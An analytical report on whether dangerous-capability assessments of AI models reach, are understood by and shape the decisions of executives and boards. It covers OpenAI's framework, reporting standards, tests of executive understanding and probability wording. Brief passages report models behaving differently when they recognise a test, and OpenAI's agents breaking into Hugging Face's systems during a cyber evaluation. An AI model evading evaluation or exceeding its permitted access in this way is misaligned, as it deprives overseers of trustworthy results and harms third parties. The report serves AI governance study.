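# Judging whether dangerous-capability assessments of AI models are understood and acted on

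## How a test result reaches the people who decide

A dangerous-capability assessment is a structured judgement, based on tests and expert reasoning, of whether an AI model could enable serious harm, such as a cyberattack on critical systems or a biological weapon built by someone who could not have made it without help. AI developers carry out these assessments before they release a new model, and government institutes and private research groups sometimes run their own. The decision maker, who may be a chief executive, a board or a regulator, then chooses whether to release, restrict, delay or stop the model.

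Even a sound assessment can fail to inform a decision. The people deciding may receive the finding after the launch, receive it without its caveats, or never read it. To find out whether any of this happened, one has to know what an assessment consists of and who handles it.

### The parts of an assessment

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Such a framework is a developer's published policy on which capability levels require which safeguards, and on who decides. Most efforts of this kind remain voluntary. The procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, consists of tests, expert judgement, a conclusion about risk and a recommendation.

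The tests come in two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and each has a preset score indicating that the model may have reached a capability threshold (the level of dangerous capability that triggers stated safeguards). "Deep dives" are slower. Experts probe the model by hand, outside groups run their own trials, and biology tests may include laboratory work. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that almost never refuses a request, with its most powerful settings and the best supporting software they have. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

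Interpreting the scores requires expert judgement. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a holistic judgement based on all the evidence, including how sound the test methods were. The next step is a conclusion about risk, which also takes the safeguards into account, followed by a recommendation to the decision maker about what to do.

### Why a test score is not yet a statement of risk

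Capability is what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts a safety standard's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The paper also separates risk analysis, the work of estimating likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, the decision on whether the result is acceptable. A test score is an input to risk analysis, but it does not establish how likely or severe the harm is, or whether the risk is acceptable.

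Suppose a model correctly answers 80 per cent of a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses. To estimate the risk, one needs to know how many people would want to misuse the answers, how much further they would get than with a search engine and a textbook, how often the developer's safeguards would stop them, and how many people the resulting attack would hurt. Two models with the same score can pose very different risks if the developer monitors the use of one and anyone can download the other.

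CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between whether a model is capable and whether it is useful to someone with bad intentions. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of graded problems, help answer the first question, and uplift studies help answer the second by comparing how people do at a task with and without the model. Both measure stand-ins for a real biological attack, since nobody would stage one as a test. Uplift studies also depend heavily on who takes part. CSET cites a 2024 RAND study of biological attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise mattered more to their success than access to a language model. Models have advanced a lot since then, so the result is a poor guide to current systems, but differences between participants are still a problem for uplift studies.

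Scores can mislead in either direction. A model may score high because it met the problems in training, or because it has a skill that does not carry over to messier work. It may score low because testers made too little effort, or because it behaves differently when it recognises a test, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for the rules of California and the European Union, states that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because the company could not show otherwise. A busy executive can easily mistake "We cannot rule it out" for a finding about the model, when it describes the state of the evidence.

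Decision makers accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. How large a harm must be to count is also a choice. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The companion document covers risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. An assurance of "no risk of severe harm" is therefore much weaker under the first definition than under the second.

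### One result on its way to the board

In 2026 OpenAI tested the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

The testers did not trust the 100 per cent result because they suspected contamination, meaning that the model had seen some of the material in training. They built a new version of the test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it broke out of the protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. In the operating system,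 it got from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI concluded from all this evidence that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels. About three weeks earlier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had said only that it could not rule this out. An executive who heard only the 100 per cent figure would have had the right conclusion, but from the weakest piece of evidence.

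Under the framework, the scores go into a Capabilities Report, together with any observations that should affect how people interpret them, such as a worry about contamination. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deep dive.

A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, the residual risk, and the limits of the information. The advisory group weighs both reports and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It may recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. For Astra, OpenAI published figures of the kind such a report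 would need. In tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring back up the refusals. OpenAI judged that the safeguards as a whole were enough for release, with tighter access to the most advanced cyber functions. Astra could therefore carry the company's highest rating for dangerous capability and an acceptable rating for risk, because the risk rating takes the safeguards into account.

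The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or his designee, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person can also decide without the advisory group, which cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice. The same person appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair.

Above him sits the Safety and Security Committee of the board. It can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision; Quartz describes a power to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The weak spot is the committee's source of information. When OpenAI made the committee independent, it said that company leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. The board therefore learns of a finding, in the ordinary run of things, from the executives whose decision it is supervising, and a caveat that fell out on the way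 to the chief executive will be missing from the board's briefing too unless a director asks for the underlying reports. (Members of an earlier OpenAI board complained that management had left them uninformed.)

This is the route on paper, but *Path to Astra* documents only the evidence and the conclusion, not the handovers between them. The company writes as "we" throughout and doesn't mention the advisory group, the chief executive or the board. The official route is also changing. In August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a new version of the framework was on its way. In the July breach, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Accounts also differ on who does the testing. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness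 team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The newest account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to the public. But it says only that the company's determinations "may" go to the advisory group. That could be loose drafting, but if it is deliberate, sending them to the group has become optional.

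OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that its two reports parallel those already in the policy of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In 2026 the two companies came to differ on who else gets to see the evidence. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, but what his company announced in November was narrower.

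### Who outside the company finds out

OpenAI signed agreements that month with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments concern whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards would catch them if they did not, rather than dangerous capability. Depending on the task, the organisations may have access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements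 exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the access over time. The objection matters here because an outsider would learn from informal conversation whether a finding had reached the people who decide. Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so publicly.

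Some government bodies test models themselves, and regulators are entitled to written reports. OpenAI said in August that it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment. It writes up its assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it uses for the EU's code of practice and, under the name Transparency Report, for California's law. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risk for EU purposes.

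The public gets the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI also published a short list of the main points, *Safety overview* (2026). The company may redact or summarise what it discloses to protect safety or its intellectual property. It also keeps editing the card after release. Astra was released on 3 September, and its system card (OpenAI, 2026) has revisions dated 22 and 29 September. Anyone who wants to know what the decision maker could have read needs the version that existed on the day of the decision.

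Hardly any of these recipients can stop a release. In OpenAI's published process, the chief executive can refuse a release and the board can overturn his decision. Neither of the two frameworks requires an outside body's consent before a launch. A government tester can issue a warning, and an embedded assessor can publish findings. A regulator can block a model only if legislation gives it that power. A state can sue, as California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, but usually after the harm has happened.

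### The five links

Between a test and its consequences there are five links. Any of the first four can break, and the failures below are invented.

- Reach: did the finding, with its caveats, get to the decision maker before the decision? An editor who wants a one-page summary cuts the sentence saying that the testers had only two days with the model.
- Understanding: can the decision maker explain the finding, say how uncertain it is, and say what would change if it were wrong? The summary reads "no assistance with weapons detected", and the chief executive tells the board that the model is incapable of giving any.
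- Use: did the finding enter the reasoning behind the decision? The report arrives in good time, an assistant files it, and the executives approve the launch without having opened it.
- Follow-through: did anyone carry out the action decided on? The board approves release on condition that engineers add a filter for questions about virology, and they never build it.
- Outcome: what happened afterwards? Luck has a share in this, so a sound decision can end badly and a careless one well.

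An executive who weighs a warning and overrules it for stated reasons has still used it. A decision alone does not show whether an assessment reached or influenced the decision-makers. For example, a company that postpones a model because its data centres are full may appear to have heeded an assessment that nobody read.

People who want to check whether assessments work disagree about which step to measure. Some would grade the written report, arguing that decision makers can only use what it contains. Others would ask the decision makers to explain the finding and its uncertainty. Those who care most about use would trace the finding through minutes, memos and drafts to see whether it was part of the reasoning. Supporters of rules fixed in advance would check whether the developer did what its own policy required once a model crossed a threshold. Others would judge by results and count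 any harm that followed.

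## Judging the written report

Outsiders can inspect the written report more easily than any other part of this process. A regulator needs only a copy to check whether it describes the test, its assumptions and its uncertainty, and two readers who disagree can point to the same sentence. Checking whether a chief executive understood a finding is harder, because the regulator has to arrange an interview and then decide how far to trust the answers. The report also remains available after the executives have left the company or forgotten what they thought.

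Supporters of this view also argue that nobody can understand what a report leaves out. Suppose testers give beginners one afternoon with a model, rather than a month, and conclude that it gives them no real help with growing a virus. If the report omits the time limit, a reader with only the report cannot tell how uncertain the finding is or what would change if it were wrong. The argument is stronger for regulators and the public than for people inside the company, because an executive can call the testers, although she would first have to suspect that something was missing.

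### Directive 203

US intelligence analysts also write for busy officials who must act on judgements they cannot check themselves. Congress required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the objectivity, timeliness and method of finished analysis. The office issued standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and 2023, according to the government's page *IC Analytic Standards*.

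The standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, early enough for its readers to act on, and informed by all the available intelligence. It must also follow nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts have to:

1. describe the quality of their sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain their uncertainty;
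3. separate information from assumptions and judgements;
4. consider alternative explanations;
5. address what matters to the reader, including the implications;
6. argue clearly, with the main message first;
7. explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use charts and other visual material where it helps.

The second standard sets a fixed vocabulary for probability. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80 per cent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 per cent. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because confidence describes how good the grounds for the judgement are, not how probable the event is. The AI developers' phrase "We cannot rule it out" would not satisfy this standard by itself, since it gives neither a likelihood nor a level of confidence.

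Under the third standard, analysts must state any assumption the argument depends on, explain what follows if it is false, and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgement. A reader needs the same information to understand a finding.

Each agency must run a programme that evaluates its products against the standards, and ODNI runs another across all the agencies. ODNI has not made its rating guide public, but *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes it. Two raters assess a report, discuss it and agree on a score from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) for each tradecraft standard except accuracy, which gets one of three labels. They add written comments, and a third rater checks their work.

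Van Gelder belonged to a research group that tested the scale. The group's main study, *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), found that individual raters agreed poorly with one another. Combining the scores of three independent raters brought agreement to a reasonable level. The official procedure also uses three people, though in a different way, and outsiders don't know how consistently it works on real intelligence reports.

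Raters in the study also said they were tempted to tick boxes. To judge whether an analyst has separated information from assumptions, a rater has to work out what the assumptions are, which can be nearly as hard as writing the report. A tired rater may instead look for a paragraph about assumptions and award the points. In a second study, scores on the scale broadly matched the judgements of the group's own members, which the group found somewhat reassuring, but there is no independent measure of a report's quality to check either against.

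Adding up the scores makes matters worse. As far as van Gelder could tell, the guide doesn't call for a total, but managers like single numbers. A report with terrible logic and excellent marks for everything else would get 21 out of 24 on the eight numbered scores. A rule that no report can be rated excellent without excellent reasoning would fix that case, but someone would still have to decide which standards should be able to block a top rating.

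Under accuracy, ODNI's directive also includes the principle that the message the customer receives should be the one the analyst meant to send. Raters cannot apply this principle from the report alone, because they would have to ask how the customer understood it.

### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to AI. This standard covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues revised it using comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. To meet all the criteria, a system card must contain the following:

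- Threat relevance: the capability and the attack scenario that each test concerns, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer.
- Construction and grading: the number and format of the questions, the scoring method, the origin of the answer key and the checks on it, and who or what graded the answers, how, and with how much agreement.
- Elicitation: the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the methods the testers used to bring out its full ability.
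- Performance: the average or best score, the margin of error, the number of runs, and any results under changed conditions.
- Baseline: how well human experts did, who they were, and what time and tools they had. If there is no human comparison, the card must explain why and offer another yardstick.
- Interpretation: the conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have overturned it, a forecast of near-term performance, how long the team had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

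The card earns one point, half a point or none on each criterion. Only information in the card counts, even if the developer has published the missing detail elsewhere, because readers should be able to find the evidence in one place. If a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the card instead.

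Two of STREAM's criteria on interpretation bear on whether a finding reached the people who decide. One concerns how long the safety team had to form its view and pass it on. The other concerns disagreements, and for full marks the developer must also explain how it dealt with them, for instance whether senior leaders knew about them before deciding on release. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company in which three of the eight safety team members dissent. Outside reviewers back the majority two to one, and the chief executive hears both sides. After two days of discussion, he keeps the risk rating but orders an earlier re-evaluation. If a real company published such an account, an investigator could compare it with minutes and witness statements. However, STREAM awards the points for the developer's statement and doesn't require proof that the briefing took place.

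McCaslin and colleagues state explicitly that they judge only the reporting. A card can meet their standard even if the tests behind it are badly flawed, provided that readers have enough information to see the flaws. The standard is also better at catching omissions than falsehoods. They cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as one reason for wanting a standard, but results manipulated in that way could look complete in a report.

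### Evaluation Cards

An official with only ten minutes will not work through 28 criteria. *Evaluation Cards* addresses this with an online tool that collects published test results and presents them differently to different readers.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) began *Evaluation Cards* with a systematic review of work on AI evaluation from 2020 to 2025. They found 748 candidate papers, kept 52, and extracted 730 recommendations about what evaluators should do or disclose. They sorted these by stage: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. Their tool covers only what evaluators usually publish, so it omits any decision that evaluators made before the test and never wrote up.

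The team also interviewed people who use evaluations. The paper's abstract gives the number as 10, but the main text and the table of participants give it as 12. They included technical evaluators, engineers and policy staff, whom the researchers found through their own networks. Four worries kept coming up: whether anyone could repeat a test, whether its documentation was complete, who had reported the score, and whether scores from different sources were comparable. The tool displays a signal for each.

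All the policy interviewees said that people in their field need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. The tool therefore opens in a summary view, where a policy reader might learn in plain language that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. A researcher can switch to a second view and see which details are missing, such as the "temperature", the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Each benchmark also has short notes on what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

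Readers are less likely to miss a caveat in a fixed place on the first screen than one on page 90 of a system card. But compression can also mislead them. One of the tool's stock sentences explains that higher scores rank higher, which could confuse someone reading about a test of dangerous capability, where a higher score is worse news. Interviewees liked the tool, and one praised the time it saved, but the team has not yet run its planned usability studies. It would need to give some policy readers a card and others the full report to learn whether they understand the message correctly.

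Reuel and colleagues then used the tool to audit about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one field needed to reproduce the result. The required fields were only temperature and maximum answer length, plus two more for tests in which a model acts on its own. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark. Developers supplied none of the basic settings in these cases, and outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of them.

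For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, the only reported result came from a single party. There were 181 groups of comparable scores published by several organisations, and in about half of them the scores differed by more than the audit's 5 per cent threshold. One organisation gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9 per cent on a general knowledge test and another gave it 61.8 per cent, and an official who had seen only one of these figures would have had no reason to doubt it.

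These numbers are only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability reports. Most of the benchmarks measure general ability. The single party is often an outside organisation rather than the developer, and results that only the developer had reported were rare among safety benchmarks (0.8 per cent). The audit also covers only what has entered the tool's databases, which are incomplete. For example, the median benchmark had documentation for 10.7 per cent of the desired fields, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation record. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a record scored 93 per cent for documentation and the others 11 per cent. The low median therefore seems to reflect missing records at least as much as missing documentation.

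Reuel and colleagues also warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a complete card as evidence of a rigorous test. Partly for this reason, they give no grades or pass marks, but they admit that they cannot fully prevent this misreading.

### How the companies' reports fared

The closest evidence on actual dangerous-capability reports comes from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. The three researchers, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. They counted 23 criteria, since some of the 28 are alternatives to each other. At least one company met 16 of them in full or in part for at least one test, and no company met any of the other seven.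 The best-documented single tests in the OpenAI and Anthropic cards each met 11 criteria at least partly, and the best in Google's card met five.

Two of their examples show how an omission can change what a reader believes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could see little more than that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, so a reader of OpenAI's card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran the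 harder version that it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

None of the three companies said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. This was a serious gap because many of the scores were high. OpenAI wrote that its models were on the verge of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. o3 matched or beat the experts on three of the company's four biological tests, yet OpenAI didn't explain why the model was still below the threshold. Google held that Gemini could not yet reliably guide someone through the hardest stages, but didn't explain how six multiple-choice tests established that. Anthropic did publish thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which of them determined its conclusion. The companies' conclusions may have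 been right, but their reports mostly did not support them.

Readers also had little way to tell how hard the testers had tried. A user who wants to misuse a model can try more than once, but Google DeepMind first reported a score on a test of AI research skills that counted only one attempt. That score was about 0.15. When Google DeepMind later recalculated it by counting several attempts, it was about 0.72.

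Some people defend the companies' high thresholds by pointing out that tests in 2025 rarely required a model to keep track of a long project or to learn as it went, so a model could beat experts on a set of questions and still be of little use to someone in a laboratory. This argument is reasonable, but it belongs in the report, where readers could weigh it and ask whether it still held for the next model. Reed and colleagues accept that holistic judgements are hard to specify in advance, but propose that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, without binding themselves to it.

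Reporting may be improving. Reed and colleagues had the impression that cards had become more detailed over time, but they did not measure this, and the three cards they examined predate STREAM. OpenAI was more candid on one point in its account of GPT-6 Astra, where it disclosed its doubts about the perfect ExploitBench score, but this is one favourable example chosen from one company. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison on a later set of cards.

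Better reports would matter less if test results rarely affected decisions, and there are reasons to suspect that they rarely do. When a safety framework is vague, a company can reconcile almost any score with the release it had planned. Anthropic's treatment of Claude 4 is some evidence to the contrary. It applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4, whose tests did not settle whether it had dangerous capabilities, than to Sonnet 4, which it judged to be below the threshold. But outsiders know of the link between the tests and the safeguards mainly from Anthropic's own report, and companies can also commission thorough reports to justify decisions they have already made.

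### The report and its reader

A high score shows that a careful reader with enough background could have learned the finding and its limits from the document. The executive may not have been such a reader, or may have read only the summary. A more complete report can even be harder for her to use, because the error margins, grading procedures and test settings that a specialist needs are extra pages for everyone else. This is why the policy interviewees wanted a separate view.

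A low score can tell us more about what the decision maker knew, but only if the graded document is the one the decision maker had. If the report that went to the chief executive omits a crucial assumption, and nobody briefed him separately, we can be fairly sure that he didn't know of it. The standards for AI, however, apply to the public system card rather than to the internal reports behind the decision. OpenAI, for instance, has internal indicative thresholds that its o3 card did not spell out. A company may publish a poor card despite having a good internal report, or a polished card with caveats that somebody added after the decision.

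## Testing what the decision maker understood

One way to find out whether a chief executive understood an assessment is to ask her to explain it. Proof that she received it is not enough. Inquiries into NASA's shuttle accidents, for instance, described managers who misjudged warnings they had received. Repeating the summary is not enough either, since she could do that without knowing how the testers reached their conclusion.

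### Documents that nobody understands

The fullest proposal for testing a decision maker's understanding is *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing a good safety case used to take so much thought that having one was fair evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues think this inference is becoming unreliable, because pressure to release quickly leaves companies less time for scrutiny and because AI tools can now produce a fluent, coherent document without anyone understanding it.

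The argument is about the people who write safety cases. Even when careful engineers wrote a case by hand, it didn't show that the executive who signed it had understood it, so part of the problem is older than AI. When the writers use AI tools, they may not be able to explain the case either, and then an executive who calls them with a question will get no help.

Coherence can be a bad sign. A case may be coherent because its writers left out awkward facts, played down dissenting experts' views, or defined the system so narrowly that the worst problems fell outside it. Barrett and colleagues call this "pathological coherence" and want reviewers to look for it. They also want reviewers to check that the argument rests on evidence, fits what people in other fields know, and uses simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision. For example, using a multiple-choice test as a stand-in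 for laboratory skill may be good enough for deciding on further testing but too crude for deciding on public release.

### The personal understanding statement

These checks improve the document. To show that she has understood it, the decision maker then writes a "personal understanding statement", in which she claims that she understands enough to make a particular decision and sets out her grounds. The statement covers four things, illustrated here with an invented company that is about to release a model:

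- The safety justification, meaning the claims, argument and evidence that the model is safe enough.
- The system in its context: which version of the model the company will release, with which safeguards, and to whom.
- The decision: what she is approving, whom it affects, and what follows if she is wrong.
- The choice of that decision over the alternatives, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers.

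Barrett and colleagues treat the choice between alternatives as a condition that must be met. An executive may understand the argument for public release perfectly and still be answering the wrong question, because nobody presented limited release as an option.

For each of the four, the decision maker has to show that she can reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. This list follows from an account of understanding that Barrett and colleagues take from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. On that account, a person who understands a subject can draw non-trivial inferences from what she knows and perhaps act on them. Barrett and colleagues wrote trial tests for a fictional robotics company, and most of the tests would also apply to the release of a model. The table gives one test for each ability.

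| Ability | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | With the safety case closed, work out how the system could lead to each kind of harm. | The account matches the case. She records anything she missed and defends anything she added. |
| Explain | Explain the system to a colleague without notes, then take 15 minutes of questions. | The colleague can restate the hazards and controls, and she never falls back on "the case says so". |
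| Predict | Say how the risks would shift under six changes that an expert has kept hidden until the test. | At least five answers are correct or well reasoned. |
| Challenge | Find two or three errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are. | She finds and explains all of them. Well-argued false alarms are acceptable. |
| Revise | Say what evidence would reverse the recommendation, in either direction. | Each condition is concrete and measurable, and bears on an important claim. |

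Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction is the ability that will matter most. It is also the hardest to fake, because the decision maker records her answer and the time before she sees the expert's answer. Another of their exercises is based on a technique that engineers use to look for hazards. The decision maker has 90 minutes, without AI assistance, to apply a fixed set of words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed" to each part of the case. For example, applying "assumed" to the claim that testers used a version of the model that never refuses would lead her to ask whether anyone had checked.

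No executive can do all of this for every technical detail, and the method does not require it. The decision maker marks each part of her statement as "direct grasp" if she can reconstruct and defend the point herself, or as "warranted deference" if she knows what role the point plays and has good grounds for trusting the people who produced it. She has to state those grounds. Someone may understand enough to decide without being able to reconstruct a virology test, provided she can say why its authors are reliable and what would follow if they were wrong.

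Good grounds for trust are hard to specify when it passes through several people. A chief executive may rely on the chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues raise this case but leave open what would justify the chief executive's trust. A company's structure can make that trust harder to justify. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members of the group that advises him on dangerous capabilities, so he cannot cite their independence as his reason for trusting them. He would need another reason, such as a record of correct predictions or the same result from an outside team.

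The statement also lists what the decision maker does not understand. For each item, she states how well she understands it and whether her decision depends on understanding it. If she does not know how a grading program works but needs only its result, she records the gap and moves on. If her decision does depend on the missing point, she must learn it, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide. She also notes any unease she cannot yet explain, which prompts a search for its cause.

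In the trial, one team member wrote in the register that they did not understand at all where the 1 in 10,000 probability in the case's main claim came from, although the decision depended on it. The case was at fault, since the team noted in its own list of objections that nobody had derived the number. Someone who signed the document without filling in a register might never have asked where the figure came from.

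### What the trial left untested

Four team members played domain expert and decision maker for an imaginary company, and each considered one of the four things to be understood. They found that drafting the statements made them admit gaps in their knowledge. This is encouraging, but they had spent 12 weeks building the case themselves. They also designed tests of understanding but never gave them to real decision makers, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass understand an assessment better, or make better decisions, than people who fail.

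Some of the marking is also subjective. In one exercise, the decision maker imagines that, six months later, her decision has proved unsafe, and she describes what she misjudged. The project group marks her answer by consensus. In another, she learns that the experts she relied on did not understand a risk either, and she marks her own answer. An auditor could not rely much on either result without an outside judge.

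Executives may refuse to sit tests, because they are busy and failing in front of their staff would be embarrassing. But much of the method can use things executives already do, such as explaining a decision to a colleague or writing a page about it for people without technical knowledge. A board committee could ask the chief executive three or four prediction questions at the meeting where it reviews a release, and record the answers in the minutes. The 90-minute exercise would make sense only for the few decisions with the gravest consequences. Even the short version would probably have to be compulsory, because the executives who volunteered would tend to be those who expected to do well. It is unknown whether the head of any AI company would accept that condition.

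### None out of twenty

Some tests of understanding need only one question. Suppose a model completes none of the 20 tasks testers give it from laboratory work with viruses. The chief executive reads this result in a summary and tells the board that the model cannot do this kind of work. Is she right?

Call the model's true success rate on such tasks p. If the tasks are independent, so that success on one says nothing about success on another, the probability that the model fails all 20 is (1 − p)^20. A model with a true rate of 5 per cent would fail every task in 36 per cent of such tests. With a true rate of 10 per cent, it would still do so in about 12 per cent of them, or one test in eight. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean sheet of failures would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

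(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, the exact one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is about 14 per cent. The result is compatible with a model that never succeeds or one that succeeds on about one task in seven, so a decision maker who concludes that the model cannot do such tasks has misread it. Even a low success rate matters when a model can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, a 5 per cent success rate gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

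An executive can also overstate the result by announcing that the model succeeds 14 per cent of the time. The testers saw no successes, and 14 per cent is an upper limit on the success rate, not an estimate of it. Strictly, the 95 per cent confidence level means that limits calculated in this way will be at or above the true rate in at least 95 per cent of tests, not that there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below this particular limit.

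The test should also cover the assumption that the results are independent. Suppose the testers wrote only five problems and made four versions of each, and the model always succeeds or fails on all four versions together. They then have five independent results rather than 20, and the upper limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 per cent. To get the limit below 1 per cent, the testers would need 299 independent tasks and no successes. Even then, the limit would apply only to tasks like those in the test, attempted with the same tools and effort.

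A chief executive needs to know that a model that failed all 20 tasks may still have some ability, and to say whether she would release it if its true success rate were 10 per cent. She can leave the formula to a statistician and record that gap in her register as harmless. A good follow-up question is what she would conclude if the model solved a 21st task. The upper limit on the success rate would rise to about 21 per cent, but more importantly, the testers would know that the model can sometimes do the work.

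### What "unlikely" means to the reader

By the time a result like this reaches an executive, someone may have turned it into words, which readers can interpret differently. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had judged that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent said he put the chance of an attack at about 65%. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

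To make probability words clearer, US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have each drawn up a table that assigns a range to each word. The IPCC defines "very likely" as more than 90 per cent and "very unlikely" as less than 10. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words were meant to convey. Readers took "very likely" to mean well below 90 per cent and "very unlikely" to mean well above 10, even when they could consult the table. Putting the numbers next to the words in the sentence helped more, and Budescu and other colleagues later found the same pattern in a study covering 24 countries.

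Official scales also differ. A 14 per cent chance counts as "very unlikely" on the American intelligence scale, where the term covers 5 to 20 per cent, but is too high for that term in an IPCC report. An executive used to one scale could misread a report written on another without noticing. Neither Kent's anecdote nor the climate studies involved people deciding whether to release an AI model, but there is no obvious reason why executives would be less prone to such misreadings. Printing the number and asking the reader what she takes it to mean is an easy precaution.

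### A short card against a full report

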